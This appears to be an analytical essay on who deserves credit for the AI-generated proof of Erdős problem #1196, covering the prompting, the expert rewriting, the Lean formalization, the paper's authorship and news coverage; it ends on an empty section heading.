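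Arb gave the same problem to the same model, and its output also influenced the paper. But the paper mentions Arb in a footnote, and Leech is not among the eight authors. Price's run differs from Arb's mainly in that it came first, when nobody knew that the model could solve the problem.

### Could anyone have done it?

Barreto told Varsity, about the pair's earlier successes, that "anyone interested in these problems could have done this". Arb's results largely support the same claim about producing a proof of #1196. Once someone had chosen the problem and the model, they needed about an hour and no special knowledge of primitive sets.

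They did need the right model. One reader in pr337h4m's discussion tried Price's prompt on ChatGPT's free plan and didn't come close to a proof. Another used the newer GPT-5.5 Pro, which returned a claimed proof after 17 minutes, with the same error term as in the May paper. A third got an answer in 20 minutes but didn't know enough mathematics to tell whether it worked. Price was in much the same position on 13 April, but he could ask Barreto.

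Arb's runs cannot show how hard it was to pick #1196 in the first place, because people already knew by then that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve it. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdos problem* reported that most attempts on Erdős problems had failed, citing a new database of attempts. According to Quanta Magazine, a DeepMind team announced in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At that rate, someone choosing blindly would need to try about 40 problems to expect one success.

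Later results also suggest that most attempts fail, though they come from harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent). Price's advantage was therefore that he kept trying problems, even though most could be expected to lead nowhere. Almost anyone with patience and a subscription could have done the same.

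Nobody had reported a solution to #1196 before Price, but others may have tried. Arb's success rate makes it unlikely, though, that many had tried with GPT-5.4 Pro. If each attempt had an 80 percent chance of success, five earlier attempts would all have failed only about once in 3,000 cases. At 44 percent, they would all have failed about once in 18. The model may also have already proved the conjecture for someone who couldn't recognize the proof and didn't show it to anyone.

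The companies had not solved #1196 first either. Bloom was surprised that, up to May, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from corporate laboratories with more advanced ones. But DeepMind was running its agent on hundreds of open problems that spring, so #1196 probably wouldn't have stayed unsolved for long.

Someone else would soon have done what Price did, but mathematicians don't usually treat that as a reason to give a person little credit. The May paper credits both Barreto and Sawin for their formula, although either one would have been enough. Pomerance could have extended his own argument to settle #728 years earlier, but he hadn't, and people on the site still recognized the AI proof as the first. If someone else would soon have found a result, the person who found it made less difference to when it arrived, but still found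 it first.

A stronger objection to crediting Price with the proof is that he was the first to give the problem to a model that could solve it, which is a different achievement from solving it. This objection would hold even if he had been the only person with access to GPT-5.4 Pro.

Barreto was replaceable too, at least as the person who drew attention to the proof. Price had also posted the answer on a site that Tao and Lichtman read, so one of them might have noticed it without prompting. But they might have taken much longer to look at it, because it would have been one more AI-generated proof from someone who could not vouch for it.

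## What did the mathematicians who checked and rewrote the proof add?

Lichtman called the raw proof of #1196 "quite poor" in Scientific American, and it needed a lot of expert work. Mathematicians checked the argument, shortened it, explained why it worked and used it to prove other theorems. AI systems helped with all of this, but much more with the checking than with the explaining.

### Checking and shortening

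Barreto looked at the proof first, and then Lichtman, Tao and others on Bloom's site went through it. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford's *Future of Mathematics Symposium* on 2 May 2026, Tao said that the proof was correct and about ten pages long, and used it as an example of how frustrating AI-generated proofs can be to read. One of its key lemmas is exactly Mertens' theorem, known since 1874. A human author would have cited the theorem, but the model proved it again without naming it, so someone reading the raw version could easily mistake this routine ingredient for the core of the argument.

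Mathematicians therefore shortened the proof partly by citing known results. According to Scientific American, Lichtman and Tao's version also conveyed the model's key insight better. The main proof that Alexeev and colleagues published takes little more than a page, apart from some standard estimates. But the model's answers could also be short. Arb's eight successful ones were perhaps two pages each.

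### Generation, verification and digestion

Tao divides solving a problem into three stages. Generation means finding a complete proof, and verification means checking that it has no errors. Digestion means understanding the main ideas, how they connect to earlier work, how someone might have thought of them and what other questions the ideas could be used to answer.

Tao told the symposium that until about 2025, all three stages were hard and people did most of the work in each. Someone who spent months finding a proof usually came to understand it along the way. AI has since made the first two stages much faster but not the third. Tao calls the result "proof indigestion" and says that a verified proof nobody understands is only two-thirds of a proof. He would judge a solution by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*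 (2026) also reports this remark.

In his blog post on the paper, Tao applied this division to #1196, writing that generation and verification were extremely rapid, while digestion was slower and needed expert human attention. On 13 April, Price had a correct proof but could not have answered questions about it, whereas several people could three weeks later.

The mathematicians could also explain why earlier methods had fallen short. Lichtman pointed out in the thread on Bloom's site that Erdős's 1935 argument already amounted to a Markov chain, though a less suitable one. This comparison suggested trying other chains on other problems, which helped turn a single surprising proof into a method.

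Tao has a stake in this argument, since digestion is much of what he did here and he wants mathematicians to reward it more. AI also helped with the digestion. The authors used ChatGPT to search the literature, proofread the paper and suggest further results. Five of the paper's remarks came from ChatGPT's suggestions, though the authors discarded several others. Someone in the thread also used Google's Gemini to look for links between Arb's proofs and earlier work on random prime factorizations.

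After the paper appeared, a participant asked ChatGPT to draw a poster explaining it, with less success. Another participant found that the poster described the steps of the downward chain wrongly and gave the wrong probabilities for the upward one, and thanked GPT-5.5 Thinking for help in discussing the errors. AI could evidently help explain the proof and correct a bad explanation, but people still had to decide what to keep.

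Tao doubts that companies can train models to do digestion well by rewarding them for it. He expects models trained this way to produce text that looks like an explanation but stresses the wrong things.

### Who supplied what for each theorem?

Alexeev and colleagues prove six theorems with the new method. They describe the AI's part in five of them, in varying detail.

| Result | Status before April 2026 | What AI supplied | What people supplied |
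|---|---|---|---|
| #1196: limit for primitive sets of large numbers | Open | First complete proof, from an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro | Final version |
| #1217: dense sets contain long divisibility chains | Open | A proof from a similar run | Final version |
| #164: the primes have the largest Erdős sum | Proved by Lichtman in 2022 | Help from GPT-5.4 Pro with the first version of a new proof | The downward chain and two key inequalities; final version |
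| Odd Banks–Martin: products of exactly *k* odd primes have the largest sum among sets whose members have at least *k* prime factors, all odd | Open | Help from an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro; numerical tests by ChatGPT | Final version; earlier share not stated |
| "2 is Erdős-strong": {2} has the largest sum among primitive sets of even numbers | Open | Help from GPT-5.4 Pro | Final version; earlier share not stated |
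| Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality | Proved by those three in 2004 | None stated | Apparently the whole new proof |

The human contribution is clearest for #164. The new proof uses a chain that starts with an amount 1/(*p* log *p*) on each prime *p* and moves it to larger and larger multiples, so that 1/(*n* log *n*) passes through every number *n*. No route contains two members of a primitive set, so the set's Erdős sum cannot exceed the starting total, which is the Erdős sum of the primes.

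This works only if, in the corresponding downward chain, the flow into each number *n* from its multiples is never more than 1/(*n* log *n*). For #1196, a small excess did no harm, because it faded as the numbers grew. For #164, the limit must hold for every number, down to 2. The people working on the proof suggested using this inequality, which holds for every *u* > 0:

$$\sum_q\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q^{1+u}}\le\frac{\log 2}{2^u-1}$$

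They also suggested that, as a consequence, if *n* = 2^*x*, the inflow to *n* is at most *x*/(*x* + ½) of the permitted amount. For *n* = 2, where *x* = 1, that is two-thirds.

The proof needs this spare capacity because the original chain can skip the primes. From 8, for example, it goes to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each. The modified chain goes to 2 instead of 1, so it reaches 2 with probability 2/3. Summed over all powers of 2, this change increases the inflow at 2 by about 16 percent of the permitted amount, which is well within the spare capacity.

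For the odd Banks–Martin conjecture, the mathematicians used a chain that removes one prime at a time and gives each odd prime *p* an extra weight of *p*/(*p* − 2). From 45, which is 3 × 3 × 5, this chain removes a 3 with probability 0.71 and the 5 with probability 0.29. The weight would require division by zero at *p* = 2. Any method would have to fail there, since Lichtman had shown that the original conjecture, which allowed 2, is false, and had then proposed the odd version.

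Lichtman had also asked whether 2 is Erdős-strong. A prime *p* is Erdős-strong if {*p*} has the largest sum among primitive sets of numbers whose smallest prime factor is *p*, and he had already proved this for every odd prime. If 2 is also Erdős-strong, the largest sum for even numbers is 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.721. Halving every member of the set turns this into a question about all whole numbers that one can answer with the ordinary von Mangoldt chain. The result gives another proof of #164, because one can split any primitive set by smallest prime factor and bound the sum of each part separately.

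The Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality limits the plain sum of 1/*n* over the members of a primitive set between *y*/*x* and *y* to at most a fixed multiple of log *x*/√(log log *x*). The authors found a short proof of the inequality but did not strengthen it, and they could not recover a sharper bound already known for the numbers up to *x*.

GPT-5.4 Pro proved two of the four new theorems in autonomous runs. People and AI both worked on the other two, but nobody has published how much each contributed. Lichtman's part in the second pair began years earlier, when he worked out which questions to ask.

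### The invariant weight

One formula in the paper has an unusually well-documented history. The weight 1/(*n* log *n*) makes the inflow and outflow of each number almost match, and Tao conjectured that a slightly different one would make them match exactly. George Lowther proved that such a weight exists, and Barreto and Will Sawin independently found a formula for it:

$$\nu(n)=\log n\int_1^\infty\frac{ds}{\zeta(s)\,n^s}\qquad(n>1)$$

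Here ζ(*s*) is the Riemann zeta function, 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and the weight of 1 is simply 1. To check the formula, add up the flow into *n* from all its multiples *nq*. The factor log(*nq*) in the weight of *nq* cancels the same factor in the chain's probabilities. The sum of Λ(*q*)/*q*^*s* that remains equals −ζ′(*s*)/ζ(*s*), so

$$\sum_q\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}\,\nu(nq)=\int_1^\infty\frac{-\zeta'(s)}{\zeta(s)^2\,n^s}\,ds=\nu(n).$$

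The last step is integration by parts.

With this weight, the total over any primitive set is at most 1, with no error term. Since ν(*n*) is smaller than 1/(*n* log *n*) by a factor of about 1 − 2γ/log *n*, it follows that

$$f(A)\le 1+\frac{2\gamma}{\log x}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log^2x}\right).$$

Nat Sothanaphan, using GPT, analyzed a variant of the main proof and halved the correction, bringing it down to γ/log *x*. For sets of numbers above 10^100, this reduces the correction from about 0.005 to 0.0025, ignoring smaller terms.

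The weight also appears in the final proof of #1217. A random upward route that starts from 1 passes through each *n* with probability exactly ν(*n*). If the Erdős sum of a set's members up to *x* grows like Δ log log *x*, a route therefore meets about Δ log log *x* of those members on average, and some route must meet at least the average number. Limiting how much the count can vary then makes it possible to find a single infinite route that meets at least about this many members at infinitely many scales. An earlier solution, posted in the site's thread on #1217, used a similar but less regular process that was messier to work with.

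People in the thread found the weight by building on one another's comments, but the model also reached essentially the same one in several of Arb's runs. This weakens any claim that refining the proof required human insight, though it doesn't change who worked out the formula in the thread.

### Who became an author?

In their acknowledgments, Alexeev and colleagues describe themselves as part of the community around Bloom's site. Several other members contributed mathematics but are not authors. Besides finding the formula for the weight, Sawin showed that similar results hold for polynomials, and Ofir Gorodetsky did the same for permutations. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 to apply similar methods to Erdős problem #858. Alexeev and colleagues name all three, along with Lowther, Sothanaphan and Arb Research, in the text or footnotes.

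The paper credits specific parts of the new work to only three of its eight authors: a computer-checked proof to Alexeev, the formula to Barreto and the conjecture behind it to Tao. It does not state what Li, Shah or Tang did, which is normal in mathematics. Judging by the formula alone, it is hard to see a mathematical reason why Barreto is an author and Sawin is not. But Barreto had also brought the proof to experts' attention, and Sawin may have declined an invitation.

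The list of authors may also partly reflect who stayed to write the paper. According to Tao, the Polymath projects, a series of open online collaborations that began in the 2000s, often started with a crowd of commenters trying every direction and ended with three or four people who wanted to pursue the most promising one. The thread on #1196 may have developed in the same way.

### The computer-checked proofs

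The paper is accompanied by Lean proofs from two sources. Math, Inc.'s Gauss, an AI system that translates ordinary proofs into Lean, generated the Lean proof of #1196. Alexeev used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to formalize two proofs of #164 and the result that 2 is Erdős-strong. Tao wrote in his blog post that two of the six main theorems had Lean proofs, but the paper's remarks add up to three. He may have counted Alexeev's work as one, since it is all in one file named after #164.

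Castelvecchi and the paper disagree over whether Barreto or Math, Inc. formalized #1196, but they are probably describing the same event in different ways. Barreto could have run the software, and the company could have released the result. He is an author of the paper, so he presumably accepted its wording.

However, the paper is inconsistent: it credits the Codex proofs to Alexeev, who used the tool, but the Gauss proof to the company that made the tool. Crediting the user in both cases would give Barreto credit for #1196, if Castelvecchi is right, while crediting the company would give OpenAI credit for Alexeev's proofs. The same choice between user and company arises with Price and GPT-5.4 Pro.

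Castelvecchi described #1196 as a rare case in which software could formalize an AI's proof automatically. Such cases soon stopped being rare, at least in number theory. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported on 21 June that AI was completing almost every formalization task in one of his projects within hours. A few weeks earlier, such tasks had taken skilled volunteers weeks.

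### What can an expert add after a machine check?

Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. According to The Stanford Daily, Lean co-founder Leonardo de Moura told the Stanford symposium that this would remain a human responsibility. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London warned at the same event that AI might formalize definitions incorrectly.

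The Lean statement of #1196 in Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* differs from the conjecture in one small way. Lean's mathematical library assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge, so a primitive set with an infinite Erdős sum would satisfy the formal inequality even though it would refute the conjecture. No such set exists, because Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum is always finite, but a reader has to know this to trust the formal statement. The risk of formalizing the wrong problem was small for #1196, which is short and clear. It was greater for #728, where people had to agree on what Erdős meant before they could decide whether the AI had solved the problem.

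The Lean proofs also do not cover everything in the paper. Alexeev's version uses flows where the paper uses Markov chains, and the authors report no machine check for #1217, the odd Banks–Martin conjecture or the Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality. For those, readers had to rely on the authors' own checking. Experts also make mistakes, as Tao did in his blog post when he stated the odd Banks–Martin theorem for numbers with "at most" *k* prime factors, where the paper has at least *k*. His version is false because, for *k* = 2, the odd primes have a sum of about 0.92, well above that of the products of two odd primes. Formalizing the statement would have exposed the mistake, since nobody could have proved it in Lean.

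Because a machine had checked the proof of #1196, experts had little to add about whether the theorem is true. They contributed by understanding the proof and finding further uses for it. Tao uses the phrase "merely true" for formalization that aims only to establish correctness, however ugly or unhelpful the code. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems likewise accepts any correct proof and does not try to measure whether the code is readable or reusable. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Castelvecchi that correctness is not enough, because the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena.

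Few AI-generated proofs get as much expert attention as this one. Tao said in May that about 20 were waiting for assessment on the wiki page that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems, up from one or two. He blames the backlog on what he calls an incentive gap. Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever proves something first, so once an AI proof exists, people have less reason to spend weeks making it intelligible. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he has since warned that exposition, publication and the community's ability to absorb results could also become bottlenecks.

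The mathematicians who worked on #1196 largely avoided this problem because understanding the proof led them to new theorems, which mathematicians already know how to credit. Under existing customs, someone who only made a machine's proof easier to read would have a much weaker claim to authorship, even if the work were just as hard.

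## How did mathematicians record who solved it?

Mathematicians described the first proof of #1196 in a database, a paper, a blog post and posts on X, and they divided the credit differently. Lichtman's phrase in the table comes from a post on X quoted in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

| Record | Wording | Who appears in it |
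|---|---|---|
| Entry on Bloom's site | "solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)" | The model and Price |
| Abstract of the paper | A method "suggested from output of GPT-5.4 Pro" | The model |
| AI disclosure in the paper | "generated by an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro" | The model |
| Tao's blog post | "first solved by an autonomous AI query (by the fifth author)" | An unnamed AI, and Price by his place in the author list |
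| Lichtman on X | "the GPT5.4 proof" | The model |

### Bloom's database

Bloom credits the model in the same terms he uses for a mathematician. In his entry on #1196, he writes that Lichtman "has proved" the earlier limit and that GPT-5.4 Pro "proved" the new one. The only difference is a note in brackets that the model was "prompted by" Price. The note doesn't credit Price with any of the argument, but it also doesn't show how small his part was. "Prompted by" would also fit someone who had steered the model through a long conversation and supplied half the ideas.

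Bloom thanks Price separately at the foot of the entry. He cites the eight-author paper as "an account of this proof and the method", which credits the eight with explaining the proof. He last edited the page on 12 May, after they had put their names to the paper, and still named the model as the solver.

Citations of the page can easily omit this attribution. Bloom asks people who refer to the problem to cite Erdős's original sources, and his suggested citation for the page contains only his own name, the problem number and the address. A mathematician who follows both instructions will name Erdős and Bloom but neither GPT-5.4 Pro nor Price. Bloom's name appears because a citation of a web page normally names whoever runs it, so he is not claiming the proof.

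### The paper's abstract and disclosure

The model gets the least credit in the abstract. Alexeev and colleagues write that they "introduce a new method", suggested by the model's output, and that they prove two conjectures from the 1960s, one of which is #1196. Someone who read only the abstract would think the model had given a hint and the authors had found the proof. That is a fair description of the general method, which people developed from the model's weights, but it understates the model's role in #1196, for which it had already produced a complete proof.

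The AI disclosure at the end of the paper corrects this impression. It attributes the initial proof to an autonomous run and links to the chat in a footnote, so readers can check the claim. However, the paper doesn't identify who started the run. Price is an author with no stated contribution, and nothing in the disclosure connects him with the chat.

The paper also states that the final proofs "have been generated and reviewed by the human authors", with AI-generated proofs as starting points where appropriate. It uses the verb "generate" for both the model's proof and the human authors' proofs, so only the words "initial" and "final" distinguish them. The sentence also implies that all eight authors produced and checked the final proofs. That is plausible for the group as a whole, but hard to reconcile with Price's remark that he can't verify such solutions.

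The paper is also inconsistent in how it credits people who ran the same model. Its footnote about Arb Research's ten runs says that Arb generated proofs "using GPT-5.4", and it credits Chojecki, also "using GPT-5.4", with answering #858. For the first proof of #1196, it names the model but not the user. Chojecki may have done much more than write a prompt, which would justify the difference in that case. But Arb did the same as Price. If the paper described Price's run the way it describes Arb's, it would say that Price generated the first proof.

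### Tao's and Lichtman's descriptions

Of the five wordings, only the one in Tao's blog post states both that the AI worked autonomously and that an author of the paper started it. The post identifies Price only by position in the author list and never mentions GPT-5.4 Pro or OpenAI. Tao describes the paper as an effort to "digest and document" recent developments, a more modest description of its authors' contribution than the one in the abstract.

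Lichtman's "the GPT5.4 proof" follows the custom of naming a proof after whoever found it. He also called it a Book proof, after the book in which Erdős imagined God keeping the most elegant proof of every theorem. In a longer post, Lichtman compared the result to an AI discovering a chess opening that people had overlooked because of their tastes and conventions. He had worked on the problem for years and had as much reason as anyone to stress the human contribution, so his readiness to credit the model with the idea is significant. He must have meant the argument, since he considered the write-up poor. His phrase also omits Price, but it comes from a short post, so the omission tells us little about what Lichtman thought Price deserved.

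Credit for a smaller discovery, the zeta process, changed from one record to the next. This is the construction with random clocks that appeared in some of Arb's runs. A participant in the thread on Bloom's site credited what was new about it to "the AI proofs (together with subsequent human analysis)". The paper describes the process as "implicit" in Arb's proofs. In the blog post, Tao calls it "the zeta process that we have discovered". Each version is defensible, because the model built chains in this way and people then recognized the process, named it and worked out its properties. But someone who read only the blog post would not learn that a model was involved.

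The participant who had ChatGPT draw a poster about the paper called it "The Glorious One plus Eight". The "One" is presumably the model, and the "Eight" are the paper's eight authors. No formal citation of the paper lists the model alongside them.

### What later citations keep

A reference list normally gives each work's authors, title and date, but not who did which part. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for generating proofs of open problems, lists the paper on #1196 by its eight authors and title. The entry is correct, but it doesn't show that a model produced the first proof.

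In-text citations are often shortened further. *LeanMarathon*, for example, cites "Alexeev et al.", which includes Alexeev's name only because it comes first alphabetically and leaves out Price's.

*LeanMarathon* describes the AI's role in #1196 in nearly the same words as the abstract, as a method "suggested by output of GPT-5.4 Pro". It says that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia autonomously solved the main case of another Erdős problem, #1051. A reader would conclude that Aletheia had done more for #1051 than GPT-5.4 Pro had for #1196. But the disclosure in the May paper uses the word "autonomous" for GPT-5.4 Pro too. *LeanMarathon* made the model's part look smaller by following the abstract's milder wording.

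By contrast, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, has a table of resolved problems that lists the AI models used but identifies each paper by a number instead of its authors. The table includes #1196 and #1217, as well as #164, which Lichtman had already proved. The survey includes a warning that the table is not a definitive count of open problems solved by AI, but a reader who missed it could easily credit AI with settling #164.

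*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper about tacit knowledge in AI-generated science, gives the fullest of these later accounts. In it, Price submitted the solution, Sothanaphan and Lichtman interpreted it and rewrote it in readable form, and the eight authors then expanded the key idea. This account credits Sothanaphan, who is not an author of the May paper. But it attributes the solution to Price's "interaction" with the model, which suggests a conversation when there was only one prompt. Scientific American also names Tao, not Sothanaphan, as the person who shortened the proof with Lichtman. Both accounts could be right, since several people worked on versions of the argument.

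### Tao's list of AI contributions

Tao set up a wiki page on AI contributions to Erdős problems after a surge of interest in late 2025. That October, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed as open on Bloom's site, but the solutions were already in the literature. Tao's page therefore separates new results from rediscoveries. It also records how much people contributed.

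The page is no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* gives these counts from a copy consulted in September:

| Category | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human involvement; no comparable earlier work found | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | No significant human involvement; comparable work found afterward | 25 |
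| AI building on literature | No significant human involvement; comparable work known beforehand | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement | 132 |
| Literature search | AI help in finding earlier work | 84 |
| Formalization | A proof or result put into a formal language | 185 |
| Rewriting | AI help with rewriting or exposition | 10 |
| Computation | AI help with calculations | 3 |

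By these definitions, the first proof of #1196 belongs under "AI standalone", because nobody contributed anything after the prompt and no earlier proof is known. The new proof of #164, for which people suggested two key inequalities, fits "human–AI collaboration". The Lean proofs count as formalization. A problem can appear in several categories, so the list can show distinctions between kinds of work that a single citation of the paper would hide.

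The categories fit the experts' work on #1196 less well. "Rewriting" covers AI help with exposition, but here people rewrote an AI's proof. A label such as "standalone" can accurately describe the first proof but leave out the weeks of human work that followed. That omission is reasonable in a list of AI contributions, but it makes the list a poor guide to how much credit the people deserve.

An entry's classification can also change. In 86 entries, AI worked without significant human help and nobody knew of comparable work beforehand, but someone later found such work for 25 of them (29 percent). If someone found an older proof of #1196, its entry would also have to be reclassified. The model would still have produced its proof, but it would not have been the first to solve the problem.

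*From Solvers to Research* cautions against reading the counts as a measure of success. The page's editors chose which cases to include, didn't record how many problems people had tried, and mixed full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Each problem also counts as one entry, whether it is #1196, which specialists had studied for years, or an obscure question that may not be difficult.

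### Is the paper's wording final?

The paper's account of the AI's role could still change. In May, Alexeev and colleagues planned to explore further applications and formalize more of the results before submitting it to a journal. They therefore decided what to say in the preprint's abstract and disclosure themselves, without demands from an editor or referee. *QED* cites the preprint, not a journal article.

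The paper gives incomplete information about its authors' interests. It lists Alexeev's address at OpenAI. The Decoder reported that Barreto plans to join the company, but the paper doesn't mention this. Although a future job is not a current affiliation, readers assessing a paper about an OpenAI model would probably want to know about it. The acknowledgments list Tao's funding and the AI tools the authors used, but include no statement of competing interests.

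These ties are a weak reason to doubt what the authors write about the model. In the abstract, the authors play down its part in the proof, whereas people connected with OpenAI might be expected to exaggerate it.

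## How did news outlets describe who solved it?

Journalists working from much the same facts named different solvers in their headlines or opening sentences. The Spectator's *AI is revolutionising mathematics* (2026) credits Price, while *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026), from the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru, credits ChatGPT. *Creative solution*, from the German technology publisher heise online, credits AI in general. BBC World Service's *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), the web page for a radio program, calls Price a "mathematician", which overstates his credentials.

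| Outlet | Date (2026) | Wording | Implied solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | April | Headline: "GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem" | The model |
| Scientific American | 24 April | Headline: "An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI" | Price |
| heise online | After 24 April | Headline: "AI solves 60-year-old Erdős problem" | AI in general |
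| Hi-News.ru | 1 May | Headline: how ChatGPT solved a problem that mathematicians had struggled with for 60 years (translated) | ChatGPT |
| The Spectator | 4 May | Opening: "he solved a 60-year-old problem" | Price |
| BBC World Service | 16 May | Subheading: "a 23-year-old mathematician used AI to crack an unsolved maths problem" | Price, using AI |
| Castelvecchi, in *Nature* | 21 May | Opening: Price broke new ground "with the help of ChatGPT" | Price, with help |
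| Physics World | 29 May | Headline: "AI-led solutions of Erdős problems" | AI, with people in a lesser role |

In this small sample, the technology sites put the AI first and the general-interest outlets put Price first. That makes sense, because people read The Decoder to find out what new models can do, while almost anyone can enjoy a story about an amateur who succeeds where experts failed, which The Spectator describes as "the outsider beating the insiders".

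### Different solvers in the same article

Scientific American seems to have changed its headline. When pr337h4m posted the article on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the link read "Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem", which was probably close to the original. Both versions name the amateur as the solver, but "armed with ChatGPT" presents the model as his tool. The newer wording, "by asking AI", suggests that the answer came from the AI, which is closer to what happened.

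The line directly below the current headline credits a different solver: "A ChatGPT AI has proved a conjecture". The article then opens by saying that Price "just cracked" the problem. The writer doesn't combine the two versions until the fifth paragraph, which refers to the question that "Price solved—or prompted ChatGPT to solve". The second half of that phrase is accurate, but many readers will stop before reaching it.

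heise online does the reverse. The headline credits AI, but in the first sentence Price has solved the problem with a single prompt. Further down, Price "was able to show with GPT‑5.4 Pro" that the conjectured limit holds, as if he had worked through the mathematics with some software to help him. Then the writer explains the idea behind the proof, and it is GPT-5.4 Pro that proposed it.

Castelvecchi makes a similar switch, writing first that Price broke new ground with ChatGPT's help, then that Price got ChatGPT to solve the problem, and a few paragraphs later that "GPT instead solved the problem" in its original language. In Physics World, Price "fed the problem statement" to the model, which found the new route. All these writers make the model the subject once they turn from the event to the mathematics, which they could hardly avoid because Price did none of that work.

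Price's own account is close to that division. In the BBC program itself, More or Less' *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), he says that he "used an AI from OpenAI to solve" the problem, that he came up with "a clever prompt", and that the model produced a solution after about 80 minutes. "Clever" overstates it, since the prompt would suit almost any problem on Bloom's site, but he doesn't claim to have come up with the argument. He also says he gave the proof to another version of the model, which found no errors.

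### Who drops out?

Headlines have room for one solver, or two at most. Longer accounts have room for everyone, but most of them still leave somebody out.

| Account | Price | Barreto | Experts' rewriting | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Named | Recognized the proof's value and alerted experts | Included | Lichtman's proof of #164 |
| The Decoder | Missing | Quoted on the method only | Missing | "Years of work", no results |
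| heise online | Named | Missing | Included | Lichtman's earlier limit |
| More or Less | Named | "Kevin", who sent the proof to Lichtman | Missing | Lichtman's proof of #164 |
| Castelvecchi | Named | Price's collaborator, who had the proof formalized | Missing | Failed attempts only |
| Physics World | Named | Missing | Missing | Failed attempts only |

Four of the six accounts don't mention that people rewrote the model's proof. One of them, in Physics World, therefore credits the model with the shorter version. It describes a route that led "naturally, in less than a page, to a correct proof", but according to Tao, the original proof was about ten pages long, and people produced the one-page version later.

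The Decoder doesn't mention Price, so a reader could think that OpenAI had set the problem or that the model had chosen it. The article quotes Barreto praising the model's method. He had two reasons to be enthusiastic, but the article discloses only that he expected to join OpenAI, not that he was Price's regular partner and had brought the proof to experts.

Only heise online explains how far mathematicians had already got, reporting that Lichtman's limit was about 40 percent above the conjectured one. Without that figure, readers may think that 60 years without a solution meant no progress. The omission also makes the result easy to exaggerate. Hi-News.ru, for example, introduces the problem under a subheading that means "the hardest problem in mathematics". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more measured, telling Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably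 interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

By August, coverage could omit the model as well. Quanta Magazine describes Price and Barreto as co-authors, with Tao, Lichtman and others, of "a May 2026 paper resolving Erdős Problem 1196". The article is about AI, so readers will guess that a model was involved. But the article never mentions that GPT-5.4 Pro had proved the conjecture in April, before the eight authors wrote their paper.

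### Who is Liam Price?

Physics World calls Price "an amateur mathematician from the US", which is almost certainly wrong. Castelvecchi places his home in southwest England, and More or Less, which interviewed him, calls him a Brit. The same Physics World passage mistakenly writes "prime sets" for "primitive sets", so the writer or an editor may have been working quickly.

His education is less clear. Castelvecchi describes him as yet to attend university, while Quanta Magazine says he left college early. The two accounts would agree if "college" meant a British school for teenagers, but the BBC program More or Less makes that less likely. In an automatic transcript, its presenter, Charlotte McDonald, introduces him as a 23-year-old Brit "with after math degree", which is probably a mishearing of "half a maths degree".

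If so, Price started a degree and gave it up, and Castelvecchi is wrong or means something narrower by "attend". Distance learning would fit all three descriptions, though none mentions it. All three agree that he has no mathematics degree, so Scientific American's phrase "no advanced mathematics training" fits either way.

News outlets differed more in what they called Price than in the facts they reported. On a single page, BBC World Service calls him a "mathematician" in the subheading and an "amateur mathematician" in the list of contributors. Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helps solve mathematical problems that have remained open for decades* calls him "a nobody", yet its text has Price himself solving the problem, while AI only "helps" in the headline. Calling him a mathematician makes it sound as though he understood the proof. The word "nobody" makes the story more surprising,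 but it is unfair to someone who had spent months on these problems and already had results.

The Spectator also got the timing wrong, reporting on 4 May that Price had solved the problem "last week" when the proof was three weeks old. The writer may have been counting from the first wave of press coverage.

### How OpenAI described the result

In a post on X on 28 April, OpenAI (2026) wrote that an Erdős problem open for 60 years "was solved with help from GPT-5.4 Pro", without saying who solved it. The post doesn't name Price, but it does name two OpenAI researchers, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, because they were about to discuss AI and mathematics on the company's podcast.

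"With help from" would suit a mathematician who had used the model for part of a proof. It's odd that OpenAI, which sells GPT-5.4 Pro, gave it less credit than Bloom and Lichtman did. The company may have been wary after October 2025, or whoever wrote the post may not have thought hard about the phrase. That October, according to heise online, some OpenAI employees claimed on X that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems when it had only found published solutions. The description of the model as a helper spread to PulseAugur, where *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro aids in solving 60-year-old math problem*, a summary written by Google's Gemini, says the model "assisted in solving" the problem.

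Bubeck was less restrained. "It is incredible", he told Castelvecchi, adding that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data. The remarks quoted in the article are about what models can do, not about Price. Lara Translate then titled its summary of the *Nature* feature *'It is incredible'*. The title doesn't show that the quote came from an employee of the company that built the model.

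### How retellings changed the story

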